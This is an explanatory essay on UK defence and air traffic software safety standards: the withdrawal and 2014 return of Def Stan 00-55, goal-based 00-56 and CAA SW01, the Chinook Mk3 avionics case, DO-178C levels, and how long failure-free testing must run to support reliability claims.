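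According to the press notes to the 2008 report, the avionics software did not meet UK airworthiness standards. The auditors were more careful in 2004, when they wrote that there was insufficient evidence to demonstrate that it did. The difference matters because a helicopter may be safe even if its owner cannot prove it.

The contract was mostly to blame. The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) attributes the trouble to the decision to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. The committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, called this "appalling". He also advised the ministry to modify off-the-shelf equipment as little as possible. Six helicopters from the same order, which the ministry left closer to the standard model, had flown satisfactorily since delivery. The contract also had gaps beyond software, as the auditors found that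 it delivered 55 of the 100 features the ministry had classed as essential.

The standards were also part of the problem. One of the main avionics contractors eventually offered access to some of its software data, but the auditors warned that analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software was "not amenable" to the required techniques. Their account of the cockpit refers to UK defence standards in general rather than 00-55 specifically, but one would expect this difficulty with a standard that prescribes how to develop software. Even so, if the ministry had written the standards into the 1995 contract, it would probably have discovered the problem before accepting eight helicopters it could not use.

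The episode also gives little support to goal-based regulation. The plan that failed was a safety case that relied on a comparison that turned out to be wrong. The new standard did not make the software easy to assess either. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues name the Chinook Mk3 as a project that suffered from a lack of clear guidance under the later, goal-based 00-56. The difficulties concerned both the engine control software and the cockpit displays.

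The Chinooks were probably not the reason the ministry withdrew 00-55, although the first audit report came out in April 2004 and the new 00-56 followed in December. The ministry had adopted its policy on ready-made software two years before the last of the helicopters arrived. It could also fix the contracting mistake without changing its software standard. In its reply to the committee, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), the ministry promised to sign no contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or identified another way to assure safety, and to count a refusal of access against a bidder.

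### The cost of convincing a regulator

Bishop and Bloomfield give a Canadian example of how expensive software assessment can be. Assessing the computer-based protection system for the Darlington nuclear reactor took about 50 person-years, probably more than developing the software. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which lost many millions of dollars in income.

Darlington is poor evidence against 00-55, which did not apply in Canada. The expense came from having to demonstrate safety to a regulator, which a goal-based standard also requires of suppliers. Bishop and Bloomfield, whose consultancy, Adelard, prepared safety cases for clients, use the example to argue that engineers should develop the safety case alongside the design. They recommend simple designs and established components with known performance, and warn that adding a safety case to a finished system is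 expensive and slow. Chapman had reported similar problems in a project that converted its code to SPARK too late.

Bishop and Bloomfield also say that 00-55 included some of their ideas about safety cases. Adelard contributed to both 00-55 and the goal-based rules for air traffic control, so the 2005 change should not be seen as one camp defeating another.

### Obsolete because the ministry said so

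In 2015 an engineer asked a mailing list on system safety whether it was acceptable to assess new software against an obsolete standard. Nick Tudor replied that it was acceptable only if the software was an upgrade to something already certified under the old standard. Inge (2015), in *Software Safety Assessment*, writing from a Ministry of Defence address, was less sure. Inge noted that a standard may become obsolete simply because the organisation that issued it says so. The organisation may no longer want to pay to maintain the document, perhaps because everyone already does what it recommends, or it may no longer want to do business in that way. Neither reason necessarily means that the recommendations are bad. Inge called this "administrative obsolescence", and thought that whether it caused a problem would depend on a project's contracts and regulations and on how closely the project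 resembled those the standard was written for.

Inge was speaking generally and did not mention 00-55. Probably not every supplier was already proving its code by 2005, but the wish to do business differently closely matches Hamilton's account. The ministry stopped requiring the old techniques but did not forbid them. Engineers evidently still wanted the old text, because Jolliffe found it remained among the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

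## How does a goal-based standard work in practice?

Under a goal-based standard, a supplier makes claims about its system, collects evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. The customer or regulator then looks for flaws in that reasoning. Issues 3 and 4 of Def Stan 00-56 applied this approach to defence equipment, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority applied it to air traffic software in a set of rules called SW01. Neither standard gave suppliers complete freedom, and by 2010 the Civil Aviation Authority was offering some of them a points table.

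### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is an assertion that could be false, such as "the display shows every new aircraft position within two seconds". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), which covers commercial off-the-shelf products, requires an argument linking evidence to any claim it supports. If a reviewer has to infer something from the log before it can support the claim, that inference is itself a claim, and someone must justify it.

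Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one, and often draw the result as a tree. The authority compares the drawing to a book's contents list and warns that it does not replace the written argument. Penny and colleagues trace the structure to a standards framework that the UK trade department published in 1990 and to a manual that Adelard published in 1998.

SW01 also separates direct evidence, which supports a claim, from backing evidence, which gives a reviewer reason to trust the direct evidence. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 670 Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003), which contains SW01, gives the example of a claim that some test results apply to a known version of a program. The direct evidence is the unique version number on every test record, and the backing evidence includes an audit of those numbers. Without the audit, a reviewer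 would have to assume that the version numbers were correct.

### Def Stan 00-56, Issues 3 and 4

The Ministry of Defence published Issue 4 in June 2007, mainly to make Issue 3 clearer. Its compulsory part is 18 pages and mentions software only when listing what a system may contain. A second part gives 82 pages of optional guidance. *The MOD procurement guidance on software safety assurance* (Caseley and White, 2009) describes further advice that the ministry compiled for buying systems with software or custom-built electronics.

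A company bidding for a contract must explain how it will meet the standard and justify any departure from it. The winning contractor then identifies the hazards and estimates the risks. It must reduce the risks by first trying to eliminate each hazard, then trying to control it by engineering, and only then relying on people. Each safety measure becomes a safety requirement, and the safety case must contain compelling evidence that the contractor has met it.

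Riskier, more complex or less familiar systems need more and better evidence. The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. Throughout the contract, the contractor must record data from the system's use, investigate anything that might refute the safety case, and act if the data does refute it.

The standard is much less flexible about management. The contractor must appoint a safety manager, set up a safety committee, write a safety plan and keep a log of hazards. The ministry decides whether an independent safety auditor is needed. The definition of "safe" also includes meeting any relevant prescriptive requirements, so a contractor cannot argue that its system is safe if it fails to meet them.

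### SW01

The Civil Aviation Authority made SW01 mandatory in December 2002. It regulates large organisations, such as National Air Traffic Services, mostly by auditing the safety cases they approve in-house, whereas smaller ones typically submit theirs for approval. The 2001 draft that Penny and colleagues describe sets four assurance objectives, each of which calls for argument and evidence:

- **Configuration consistency:** all the evidence relates to a known version of the program and to known data and documents.
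- **Requirements validity:** the safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for adequate safety.
- **Requirements traceability:** engineers can follow every safety requirement into the design and the finished software, and the software's other functions do not harm safety.
- **Requirements satisfaction:** the software meets its safety requirements.

To establish requirements validity, the supplier must show that the safety requirements are the right ones to prove. The supplier of a ship's wind alarm that ignores gusts, for example, would have to argue that average wind was the right measure. Each requirement must cover function, timing, robustness, reliability, accuracy, use of resources and tolerance of overload, or the supplier must justify leaving one out. New requirements can also arise late, for example if the choice of an operating system introduces hazards that nobody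 considered when writing the original list.

Before publication, the authority made freedom from interference by other functions a fifth objective, separate from traceability. It also dropped the requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) from the main objective, so an operator has to show only that the software's risks are tolerable.

The amount of evidence depends on the assurance evidence level, which runs from 1 to 5. For each level, the table gives the worst consequence of failing to meet the requirement and what the Civil Aviation Authority expects if the evidence comes from testing. Each level adds to the ones above it in the table.

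| Level | Worst consequence | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Statements that the tests followed good practice and met their criteria |
| 2 | Slight reduction in safety margins | The test criteria, specification and results |
| 3 | Major reduction, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow | Reports that check the criteria, data and results |
| 4 | Large reduction, such as aircraft coming seriously too close | Assessment by an independent department |
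| 5 | Complete loss of safety margins, such as an accident | Assessment by an independent organisation |

The operator of the air traffic service chooses the level, starting from the worst consequence and subtracting one to four levels if other defences would prevent the harm. Requirements change too often during development for the regulator to approve each level as it is set, so the regulator reviews the levels when the operator presents the system for approval. Penny and colleagues also wanted the level to reflect the project itself, with more scrutiny for a novel design or a long chain of subcontractors, but they could not find an acceptable way to write this into the rules.

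At the higher levels, the authority expects a second, independent argument that the software meets a requirement. The operator can have a separate team repeat the same kind of reasoning, use a different kind of evidence, or do both. The second argument need not establish the whole claim, but its result must not contradict the main argument. Penny and colleagues give two reasons for requiring it. A single source of evidence may "run out of steam" before it shows that a demanding target has been met, and people are more likely to miss something in a longer argument.

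### A two-second limit, from claim to review

Suppose an operator wants to install the air traffic display discussed earlier, which must not show controllers old positions as though they were current. One of the authority's sample requirements, for a computer that processes radar data, allows position updates to be more than two seconds late at most 4 × 10⁻³ times per hour. The operator might adapt this to claim, "With up to 350 aircraft in view, the display shows each new position within two seconds, with no more than four late updates in 1,000 hours."

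The operator decides that stale positions could let aircraft come seriously too close, which is level 4. A separate monitor turns any old position grey, so the operator lowers the level by one, to 3. The monitor then needs its own safety requirements.

The claim needs five sub-claims, one for each objective in the published rules. The evidence in this table is hypothetical.

| Sub-claim | Direct evidence | Backing evidence | What would rebut it |
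|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds is the right limit | A hazard analysis of what controllers do with late positions | A check by people who did not write the requirement | A simulator trial in which controllers misjudge distances with a shorter delay |
| The software meets the limit | A worst-case timing analysis, and timed tests with light, normal and maximum traffic | Proof that the test traffic resembles real traffic, and that the analysts and their tools are competent | A test that takes longer than two seconds |
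| The requirement is traceable | Links from the requirement to the design that the engineers tested | A check that the linking tool catches gaps | A design change that nobody linked to the requirement |
| Nothing else delays the display | An analysis of everything that shares its processor | A check of what the analysts assumed about the operating system | A weather map that takes over the processor while it loads |
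| The evidence concerns this version | Matching version numbers on the program, tests and analyses | An audit of the numbering | A test result from an earlier version |

For timing claims at level 3, SW01's guidance makes analysis the main argument and testing the second. Analysts look for the slowest path through the software and add up its steps.

```
Wait for the processor to become free             200 ms
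Update 350 aircraft, at 3 ms each               1,050 ms
Redraw the screen                                 450 ms
Slowest case                                    1,700 ms
Limit                                           2,000 ms
```

The tests then measure the actual delay with few aircraft, normal traffic and all 350. The operator also needs evidence that late updates stay within the permitted rate. If that evidence comes from test running, the guidance sets a statistical confidence of 95%. Assuming late updates occur at random at a constant rate, this takes about 750 hours of realistic running without a late update, because exp(−0.004 × 750) is about 0.05. That is three times the permitted average interval of 250 hours, so the required time soon becomes impractical for much rarer failures.

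Suppose another airport already uses the display, and its records show that the screen once froze for ten seconds with 300 aircraft in view. Four late updates in 1,000 hours are acceptable, so a single freeze does not necessarily exceed the allowed rate. But it contradicts the timing analysis, which found that no update can take more than 1.7 seconds. Under the guidance, the operator should identify such evidence explicitly and, if it cannot resolve the contradiction, treat the requirement as unmet.

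The supplier investigates and finds that a weather map was loading at the time. The sub-claim about interference was therefore false, and so was the assumption that the display never waits more than 200 milliseconds for the processor. The supplier limits the map's share of the processor, which fixes the fault but creates a new version of the program. The earlier tests were run on the old version, so the operator must repeat them or argue that they still apply.

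Penny and colleagues' own example of a reviewer's question is what evidence the supplier has that display updates occur within a given number of seconds. A checklist in the authority's 2010 guidance suggests how a reviewer might follow this up:

- Did the operator set the two-second limit through its own safety management, or did it borrow a contractor's?
- Do the tests cover the most extreme conditions in which the display will have to work?
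- Does every document that the argument cites exist, and does it concern this display?
- Does any evidence from elsewhere contradict the claim?

The checklist also covers spelling mistakes. The timing tests deserve more of a reviewer's time, because the Civil Aviation Authority found that operators commonly tested accuracy well enough but timing too little.

### What the regulator still fixes

In SW01, only the objectives are compulsory. The authority calls everything else guidance, and an operator may use another method if the authority agrees. The guidance is fairly restrictive for an operator without its own method, because it lists the acceptable sources of evidence for each attribute at each level. For instance, tests alone can support a timing claim at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. If an operator relies on a systematic set of tests to show that the software meets a requirement,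 the software must pass all of them.

Penny and colleagues defend such limits because suppliers may follow any of several international standards, and the regulator needs comparable assurance from all of them. They also argue that clear limits discourage suppliers from preparing arguments that have no chance of success.

The authority limited the evidence but did not ban the older techniques. The 2003 rules list Def Stan 00-55, which was still in force, as one of the standards that may be effective for producing evidence. At level 5, the guidance calls for "proof" that the timing is correct, but defines proof as "convincing evidence", which need not be mathematical.

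According to the 2010 guidance, an operator who claims that SW01 does not apply because equipment contains no software, or none that affects its safety functions, must support that claim with an argument in the safety case.

### Why suppliers struggled

In 2001, Penny and colleagues also reported that specialists hired from outside might not know the industry or how the contractor had made the product. Some contractors had run tests that did not address the safety goals. If nobody had timed the display under heavy traffic, a specialist who arrived at the end could do little except ask for more tests.

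They repeated Bishop and Bloomfield's advice to develop the safety argument alongside the design, and also proposed:

- sharing successful safety cases through industry clubs;
- publishing worked examples and templates, although commercial confidentiality would make real cases hard to obtain;
- using software tools to build and review arguments (Adelard, where two of the paper's authors worked, offered one);
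- reusing the justification for a common component, such as an operating system, in several projects.

They thought that commitment from management mattered most, and expected full adoption to take several years.

In 2010, more than seven years after SW01 became mandatory, the Civil Aviation Authority reported that everyone agreed with its principles but that operators were unsure how to satisfy them. It believed that most operators' current practices could not produce the evidence needed for full compliance. It responded by publishing templates for off-the-shelf equipment, with most of the argument already written and gaps for references to the evidence.

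The guidance also scores the evidence that the equipment meets its safety requirements. An operator needs 100 points for function, which it earns by testing every functional safety requirement. It also needs 100 points for integrity, which means how rarely the equipment fails. The table shows some of the integrity points available when the strictest requirement allows no more than one failure in 10,000 hours.

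| Evidence | Integrity points |
|---|---|
| Full test at the factory | 20 |
| Full test on site | 20 |
| Continuous test running by the operator | 50 for a week, 70 for a month |
| Use for staff training | 20 for a week, 40 for a month |
| Service elsewhere of the same system on the same platform | 10 for one year, 80 for ten |
| Supplier's experience and expertise | Up to 20 |
| Supplier's design and development methods | Up to 30 |

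Testing can contribute at most 90 integrity points, and a factory test, a site test and a week of continuous running are together worth all 90. The operator can get the last 10 by evaluating the CVs of the supplier's key staff, even if the CVs give only "low confidence" in their expertise. A week is 168 hours, so on its own it provides little evidence about a failure that should happen once in 10,000 hours.

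The authority acknowledged that the weightings were subjective. It based them on good practice in 2005 and planned to make them more objective in stages. It also restricted the scheme to requirements with a wide safety margin and expected operators to watch new equipment closely at first. The templates assume simple equipment, such as a modem. By the authority's reasoning, they do not suit a radar data processor, but it let operators use them for one.

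Penny and colleagues hoped that goal-based rules would replace a "tick-box mentality" with argument. Operators using the 2010 guidance still had to present an argument, but the regulator had written most of it, and operators could show that their evidence was sufficient by adding up a score. That probably helped small airports that wanted to buy a modem. It also made the rule more prescriptive, because the regulator now decided how much each kind of evidence counted.

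### How much evidence is enough?

The authority justifies accepting weak evidence mainly by the wide safety margin. In its illustrative example, other defences are strong enough that the equipment could fail once in 100 hours without causing too many accidents. But an operator could rely on that figure only with absolute confidence in the evidence, which is impossible. The operator must instead set the requirement at one failure in 1,000 hours if its confidence is high, 10,000 hours if it is medium, and 100,000 hours if it is low.

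The authority quotes similar Ministry of Defence guidance to Issue 3 of 00-56. Under this guidance, figures backed by high-confidence evidence should err towards pessimism. Medium-confidence figures may be too optimistic by a factor of about 10, and low-confidence figures by a factor of about 100. The authority's thousandfold margin would cover even the largest of these errors.

A month of running without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, that equipment fails less often than about once in 240 hours. That is far short of one in 100,000, but it meets the one in 100 that the operator needs. The trade is therefore more sensible than it looks in the points table, at least for equipment whose other defences are as strong as the operator believes. The authority concedes that nobody can objectively confirm the relationship it assumes between risk, failure rate and confidence.

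Menon, Hawkins and McDermid address the same problem for the ministry's standard in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009). They call the sufficiency of evidence one of the most subtle questions in constructing a safety argument. They propose a framework for assessing how much assurance the evidence and claims provide, and a vocabulary for the factors that affect it. They use sample discussions to show how these factors can interact.

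A points table accounts poorly for how pieces of evidence interact. A factory test and a site test earn 20 points each even if both replay the same recording of air traffic, in which case the second may add little. Engineers with a shared vocabulary can at least identify and discuss that problem. They still have to decide when to stop collecting evidence, and Issue 4 sets no threshold. The contractor and the ministry official responsible for the system's safety must agree that the evidence is sufficient. If they cannot, they negotiate with an independent arbitrator.

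## Why did Def Stan 00-55 return in 2014?

The Ministry of Defence reissued Def Stan 00-55 because the goal-based 00-56 had left its suppliers without clear guidance on software. The new 00-55 sets a few objectives and steers suppliers towards civil standards for meeting them. Some of those standards are fairly prescriptive, but the Ministry did not bring back compulsory proof.

### Nine years without a software standard

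Jolliffe reported in January 2014 that the software guidance expected from 00-56 "proved elusive", despite several attempts to give the ministry suitable material. Engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, and the ministry needed clarity and consistency when it bought safety-related software. It therefore decided to reissue 00-55.

The downloads are weak evidence that anyone wanted the old rules back. Engineers who maintain an old system may need an old standard because their contract specifies it. The wish for consistency is stronger evidence, because it conflicts with the flexibility that Hamilton promoted in 2005. If every contractor may choose how to show that its software is safe, two project teams can accept quite different evidence for similar products.

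Buyers had also lost a convenient shorthand, the ministry's integrity levels. Inge (2013), in *SIL ratings to be scrapped?*, recalls that the ministry defined these levels in the 1996 issue of 00-56 and also used them in 00-55. It removed them from the compulsory part of 00-56 in 2004, and the guidance then discussed integrity only in general terms. Inge was replying to a rumour that the levels were about to disappear, and thought it might have come from the revision of 00-55, which was under way by August 2013.

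Researchers at the University of York had already tried to fill the gap. They wrote a Standard of Best Practice, at the ministry's request, on how software could comply with 00-56, and completed its first issue in August 2009. According to Menon and colleagues, it covered topics ranging from off-the-shelf software in safety-critical systems to the military use of DO-178B, then the civil aviation software standard.

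The York guidance was mostly about decisions. For each one, it told managers what information they needed, what to compare it with and which criteria to apply. A manager reviewing a safety argument could let development continue, require extra safety work as it continued, have some steps repeated or stop it. If managers decided to stop, they would first look for a way to contain the problem, so the project did not necessarily end. But they could not move on to accepting the software until they had judged the safety argument acceptable.

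The criteria relied on the idea of an "assurance deficit", meaning missing information that reduces confidence in a safety claim. Menon and colleagues think such deficits are almost inevitable. A supplier can justify leaving a deficit in place if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit, which is the ALARP test applied to evidence. Suppose nobody knows how an air traffic display behaves when its memory is nearly full. The supplier could not justify leaving this unknown if an engineer could find out with a day of testing, but it might if finding out required buying the source code of an entire operating system and the display had some other protection.

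Menon and colleagues deliberately gave developers no explicit instructions on how to build software, because they thought that would conflict with a goal-based standard. This was consistent, but it probably made the guidance less helpful, since a supplier could learn what a good argument looked like and still not know which tests the ministry would expect. Two of the same researchers kept working on the problem. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) proposed detailed guidance on what defence projects should expect from software suppliers, to avoid "ambiguity, inconsistency and uncertainty".

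### What the new standard requires

The ministry published the new 00-55 on 12 December 2014 as an interim issue. It issued further versions in April 2016 and July 2021, and now writes the number as 00-055. *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3* (Parsons, 2014), a notice for a workshop on the draft, described the ministry as "resurrecting" the standard, although the ministry had changed the title and much else.

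The new title refers to "programmable elements", which means software and chips that engineers can configure for a particular job. The 1991 version covered only software. Engineers can often build the same function either way, so a rule that covers only one gives them a reason to use the other.

DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, lists five objectives for the supplier:

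- define safety requirements that address the element's contribution to hazards;
- maintain those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones;
- demonstrate that the element satisfies them;
- identify and mitigate the effects of unintended behaviour;
- establish confidence in all of this in proportion to the element's contribution to risk.

These objectives are close to those in the Civil Aviation Authority's SW01. By the 2021 version, the ministry had widened the objective on unintended behaviour to include hazards from the data the element generates or uses, and had added a sixth objective to address the safety consequences of elements that adapt their behaviour.

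The ministry calls what the supplier has to achieve "design integrity". Its 2023 guidance to 00-056 explains that hazards and failures can be observed but integrity generally cannot, because it depends on how engineers design, build and maintain the product. The buyer therefore has to look at how the supplier did the work. *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's code of practice for munitions, concludes that a rigorous development process is the "only viable method" of dealing with hazards from software faults, because these faults appear only under particular conditions and most programs are too complex to test under every condition.

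That is closer to the thinking of 1991 than to that of 2005, and it is too strong. A mechanical interlock can stop a weapon from firing whatever its software does, and the Ministry of Defence's own 2023 guidance suggests redundancy and diversity to reduce dependence on a critical component.

The ministry does not specify the development process itself. According to the munitions code, no military development standard for programmable elements currently exists, so the supplier proposes a civil one and agrees it with the responsible official. The code lists three in order of preference:

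1. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry;
2. DO-178B or DO-178C, for software in aircraft;
3. DO-254, for electronic hardware in aircraft.

The 00-055 committee has assessed all three standards and written instructions for adopting them. A supplier that follows these instructions can skip the independent evaluation required for any other standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) also lets a supplier use different practices altogether, but the supplier must propose and justify them.

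### The gap between civil and military needs

A civil standard may not cover everything that matters in a war. The supplier must make up the shortfall in evidence, which the ministry calls the "Military Delta". The civil standard might omit something the ministry needs, such as an independent safety audit. It might also demand a safety feature that would make the equipment useless in combat, or work that is unnecessary because the forces use the product in a more limited way than civilians do.

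To make up for missing evidence, the supplier can develop the software to a higher integrity level, test it more thoroughly, have it independently reviewed, or redesign the system to rely less on the software. The supplier must also consider cyber attack as a possible cause of dangerous failures. The 2023 guidance warns that editions of IEC 61508 before 2010 do not deal adequately with security, and that MIL-STD-882E, the American military's system safety standard, does not address it directly. The ministry also lists artificial intelligence as a likely gap in civil standards.

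Under the original 00-55 of 1991, the supplier of a safety-critical wind alarm for helicopter landings would have had to specify it mathematically and prove the code. Today the supplier would start with a hazard analysis, agree to use IEC 61508, and develop the alarm to the resulting integrity level. It would then look for gaps. For instance, an attacker might alter the stored wind limits, or the ship's crew might load the limits for the wrong helicopter. The supplier could still use formal methods, and it would have to explain in its safety summary how the resulting evidence met the six objectives.

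The 2021 version is meant to apply to any technology, although the ministry concedes that it will probably never fully do so. If the standard does not cover a technology, the supplier must devise a way to fill the gap and get a safety committee to agree to it. This is more flexible than the original standard, but it means the supplier and the committee have to negotiate the hardest cases.

The new arrangement still leaves some things unclear. According to the munitions code, the two requirements people most often overlook before signing a contract are agreeing which civil standard the supplier will use and agreeing how much safety evidence it will deliver. When they neglect the second, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. Eight of the Chinooks had the same problem two decades earlier.

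### The 2023 compliance matrix

The ministry kept 00-056 as its standard for managing the safety of whole systems. DE&S reported in 2015 that the sixth issue remained goal-based and came with templates for compliance matrices, tables in which a bidder states how it will meet each clause. In October 2023 the ministry added a general matrix to the guidance. It also replaced every "should" in the compulsory part's requirements with "shall", to avoid "commercial ambiguity".

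The ministry marks clauses in the matrix as mandatory, tailorable or partially tailorable. The bidder answers with full compliance, full compliance by an alternative means, partial compliance or a waiver. The answers below are hypothetical.

| Subject of the clause | Ministry's marking | Possible answer from a bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a safety management system | Mandatory | Full |
| Producing a safety management plan | Partially tailorable, because a plan may already exist | Full, by an alternative means: the company's existing plan |
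| Safety audits by the contractor | Tailorable, because the ministry may hire someone else | Waiver |
| Formal agreement of any deviation | Mandatory | Full |

Only the ministry can tailor the standard, though a bidder may propose changes. The ministry can add clauses, and it can change even mandatory ones for a robust reason, such as a conflict with the rules for military aircraft. A clear matrix may help a bidder win the contract, and the agreed version becomes part of the contract once the parties sign.

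This is stricter about paperwork than about engineering, since the mandatory clauses shown above concern management and agreement, and none of them names a programming method. A matrix probably helps a buyer compare bids and notice omissions. It can show that a bidder has promised a safety case, but a reviewer still has to read the safety case to judge its argument. The ministry strongly encourages a good safety culture but sets no requirements for one, because it recognises that a contract cannot enforce it.

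### Why civil aviation kept DO-178C

While the ministry was changing its mind, civil aviation kept and revised its prescriptive standard. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards with industry, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text.

DO-178C has five software levels. The aircraft's safety assessment sets the level according to the worst effect a software failure could have, and the level determines which objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

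| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Many of DO-178C's objectives concern the quality of requirements, design and code, or the links between them. Others specify how thoroughly tests must exercise the program. The wind alarm from the discussion of 00-55 can illustrate these objectives, although DO-178C would not apply to a ship.

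```
The alarm is on when:  sensor_failed or wind > limit

Test 1:  sensor working, wind low   ->  alarm off
Test 2:  sensor failed,  wind low   ->  alarm on
Test 3:  sensor working, wind high  ->  alarm on
```

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 meet both requirements, but they would pass even if a mistake made the program fail to detect high wind. At level A, the developer must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which requires Test 3. Engineers call this requirement modified condition/decision coverage.

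An objective like this is quite prescriptive, but the developer has more freedom than under the 1991 version of 00-55. DO-178C does not impose a programming language or require proof. A supplement lets developers use formal methods in place of some tests. Developers may also propose an alternative method if they explain how it satisfies the objectives and the certification authority agrees. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance with its regulations.

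This flexibility probably helped DO-178C survive, as did the nature of the industry. Civil aircraft manufacturers repeatedly certify similar products and sell them in countries whose regulators recognise the same standard. Rushby expects prescribed methods to work well in stable fields like this. The ministry, by contrast, buys everything from bullets to aircraft carriers, and often buys products that someone else designed for another purpose. The survival of DO-178 doesn't show that it makes software less faulty, since an industry may keep a standard partly because changing it would be expensive.

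Other industries have kept prescriptive standards too. IEC 61508 has tables that recommend techniques for each integrity level. For specifying software, it highly recommends formal methods only at the highest of four levels, and developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. The 2023 guidance notes that IEC 61508 doesn't explicitly require a safety case, so a defence contractor has to build one from the other documents. ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, also has tables of recommended methods, but it does require a safety case.

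The withdrawal of 00-55 in 2005 was therefore one customer's decision about one standard. Several industries kept using prescriptive software standards, and the ministry itself has relied on some of them since 2014.

### Comparing the approaches on a set of brakes

*Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2013) compares the two approaches using the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. It describes how engineers could write a safety case for the software, and then how prescriptive guidelines could provide assurance for it.

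Prescriptive standards were more predictable for developers. A developer working to DO-178C at level A knows the 71 objectives from the start and can plan and budget for them, but one writing a safety case may discover late in the project that a reviewer finds the argument unconvincing and wants more evidence.

Compliance with the prescriptive guidelines was also easier to check. An assessor can go through a list of objectives and look for the corresponding records. With a safety case, the assessor has to understand the argument and decide whether the evidence supports it, and two competent assessors might disagree.

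A safety case gives the reasons for believing a system is safe more explicitly than DO-178C records do. Suppose the hazard is that the brakes come on during the take-off run. DO-178C records can show that engineers traced and tested every requirement, but they leave largely implicit why this makes unwanted braking sufficiently unlikely. In a safety case, the engineers have to state that reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge it by asking, for example, whether a faulty wheel-speed sensor could make the software act as if the aircraft had already landed.

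Hawkins and colleagues could not determine which approach takes more effort. This matters to a regulator because cost was one of the main complaints against the original 00-55.

They concluded that the approaches can complement each other, and that an explicit argument is useful even to a developer who follows a prescriptive standard. The current 00-055 combines them similarly. The supplier follows a civil standard, then explains in a safety summary how the evidence supports the claims about its product.

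The comparison covers only one system, and the researchers worked through both approaches on paper. A fairer test of predictability or cost would have separate teams take the same brakes through certification by each route. Three of the four researchers had written the York guidance on safety arguments for the ministry, so they were hardly neutral about the value of such arguments, although they credited prescription with real advantages. The comparison also cannot show which approach would have made the brakes safer, because nobody built a set under each approach and put both into service.

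## Can testing show that software is safe enough?

Testing can show that software rarely fails, but it can't show that failures are rare enough for the most dangerous uses. An operator could check in about four months that an air traffic display fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. For flight controls, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the same kind of test would take about 342,000 years.

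A performance-based rule needs a measurable result, and the obvious one for software is its failure rate. But good safety software fails so rarely that even if someone had built the aircraft brakes under both approaches and put both sets into service, it might have taken decades to learn which was safer.

### How long a test has to run

Software does not wear out. A faulty program fails whenever it meets the conditions that expose the fault, and it has a failure rate only because those conditions arise unpredictably. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore treats failures as random events, even though the program itself is either right or wrong.

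If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, we can derive the highest value of λ that is still plausible after a test with no failures.

```
Chance of t hours without failure:   exp(−λt)
Set that chance to 5%:               exp(−λt) = 0.05
Take logarithms:                     λt = ln 20 ≈ 3
95% upper limit on the rate:         λ ≈ 3/t
```

If the software's true failure rate were above 3/t per hour, it would have less than a 5% chance of running for t hours without a failure. So a supplier who claims at most one failure in 100,000 hours needs 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

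| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

Extra copies help only if each receives its own realistic inputs, rather than the same recording of air traffic.

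Software that meets the claim can also easily fail the test. A program that fails on average once in 100,000 hours meets the claim, but has only a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without failing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail less than once in about 2.8 million hours. If it fails once during the test, the supplier needs about 470,000 hours in total to support the same claim, provided nobody changes the software. If the supplier fixes the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again.

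Some software acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For this software, the rule applies to the number of demands instead of hours. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands needs 30,000 successes, which would take three weeks in a simulator at one a minute. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for slow systems like this. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so their tests can't be sped up much.

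### Tests have to resemble use

The most demanding assumption behind the 3/t rule is that each kind of input occurs as often in testing as it will in service. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to use an existing operating system in a safety function at the third of IEC 61508's four integrity levels. The customer has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. The rule requires only 30 million, so the evidence looks ample.

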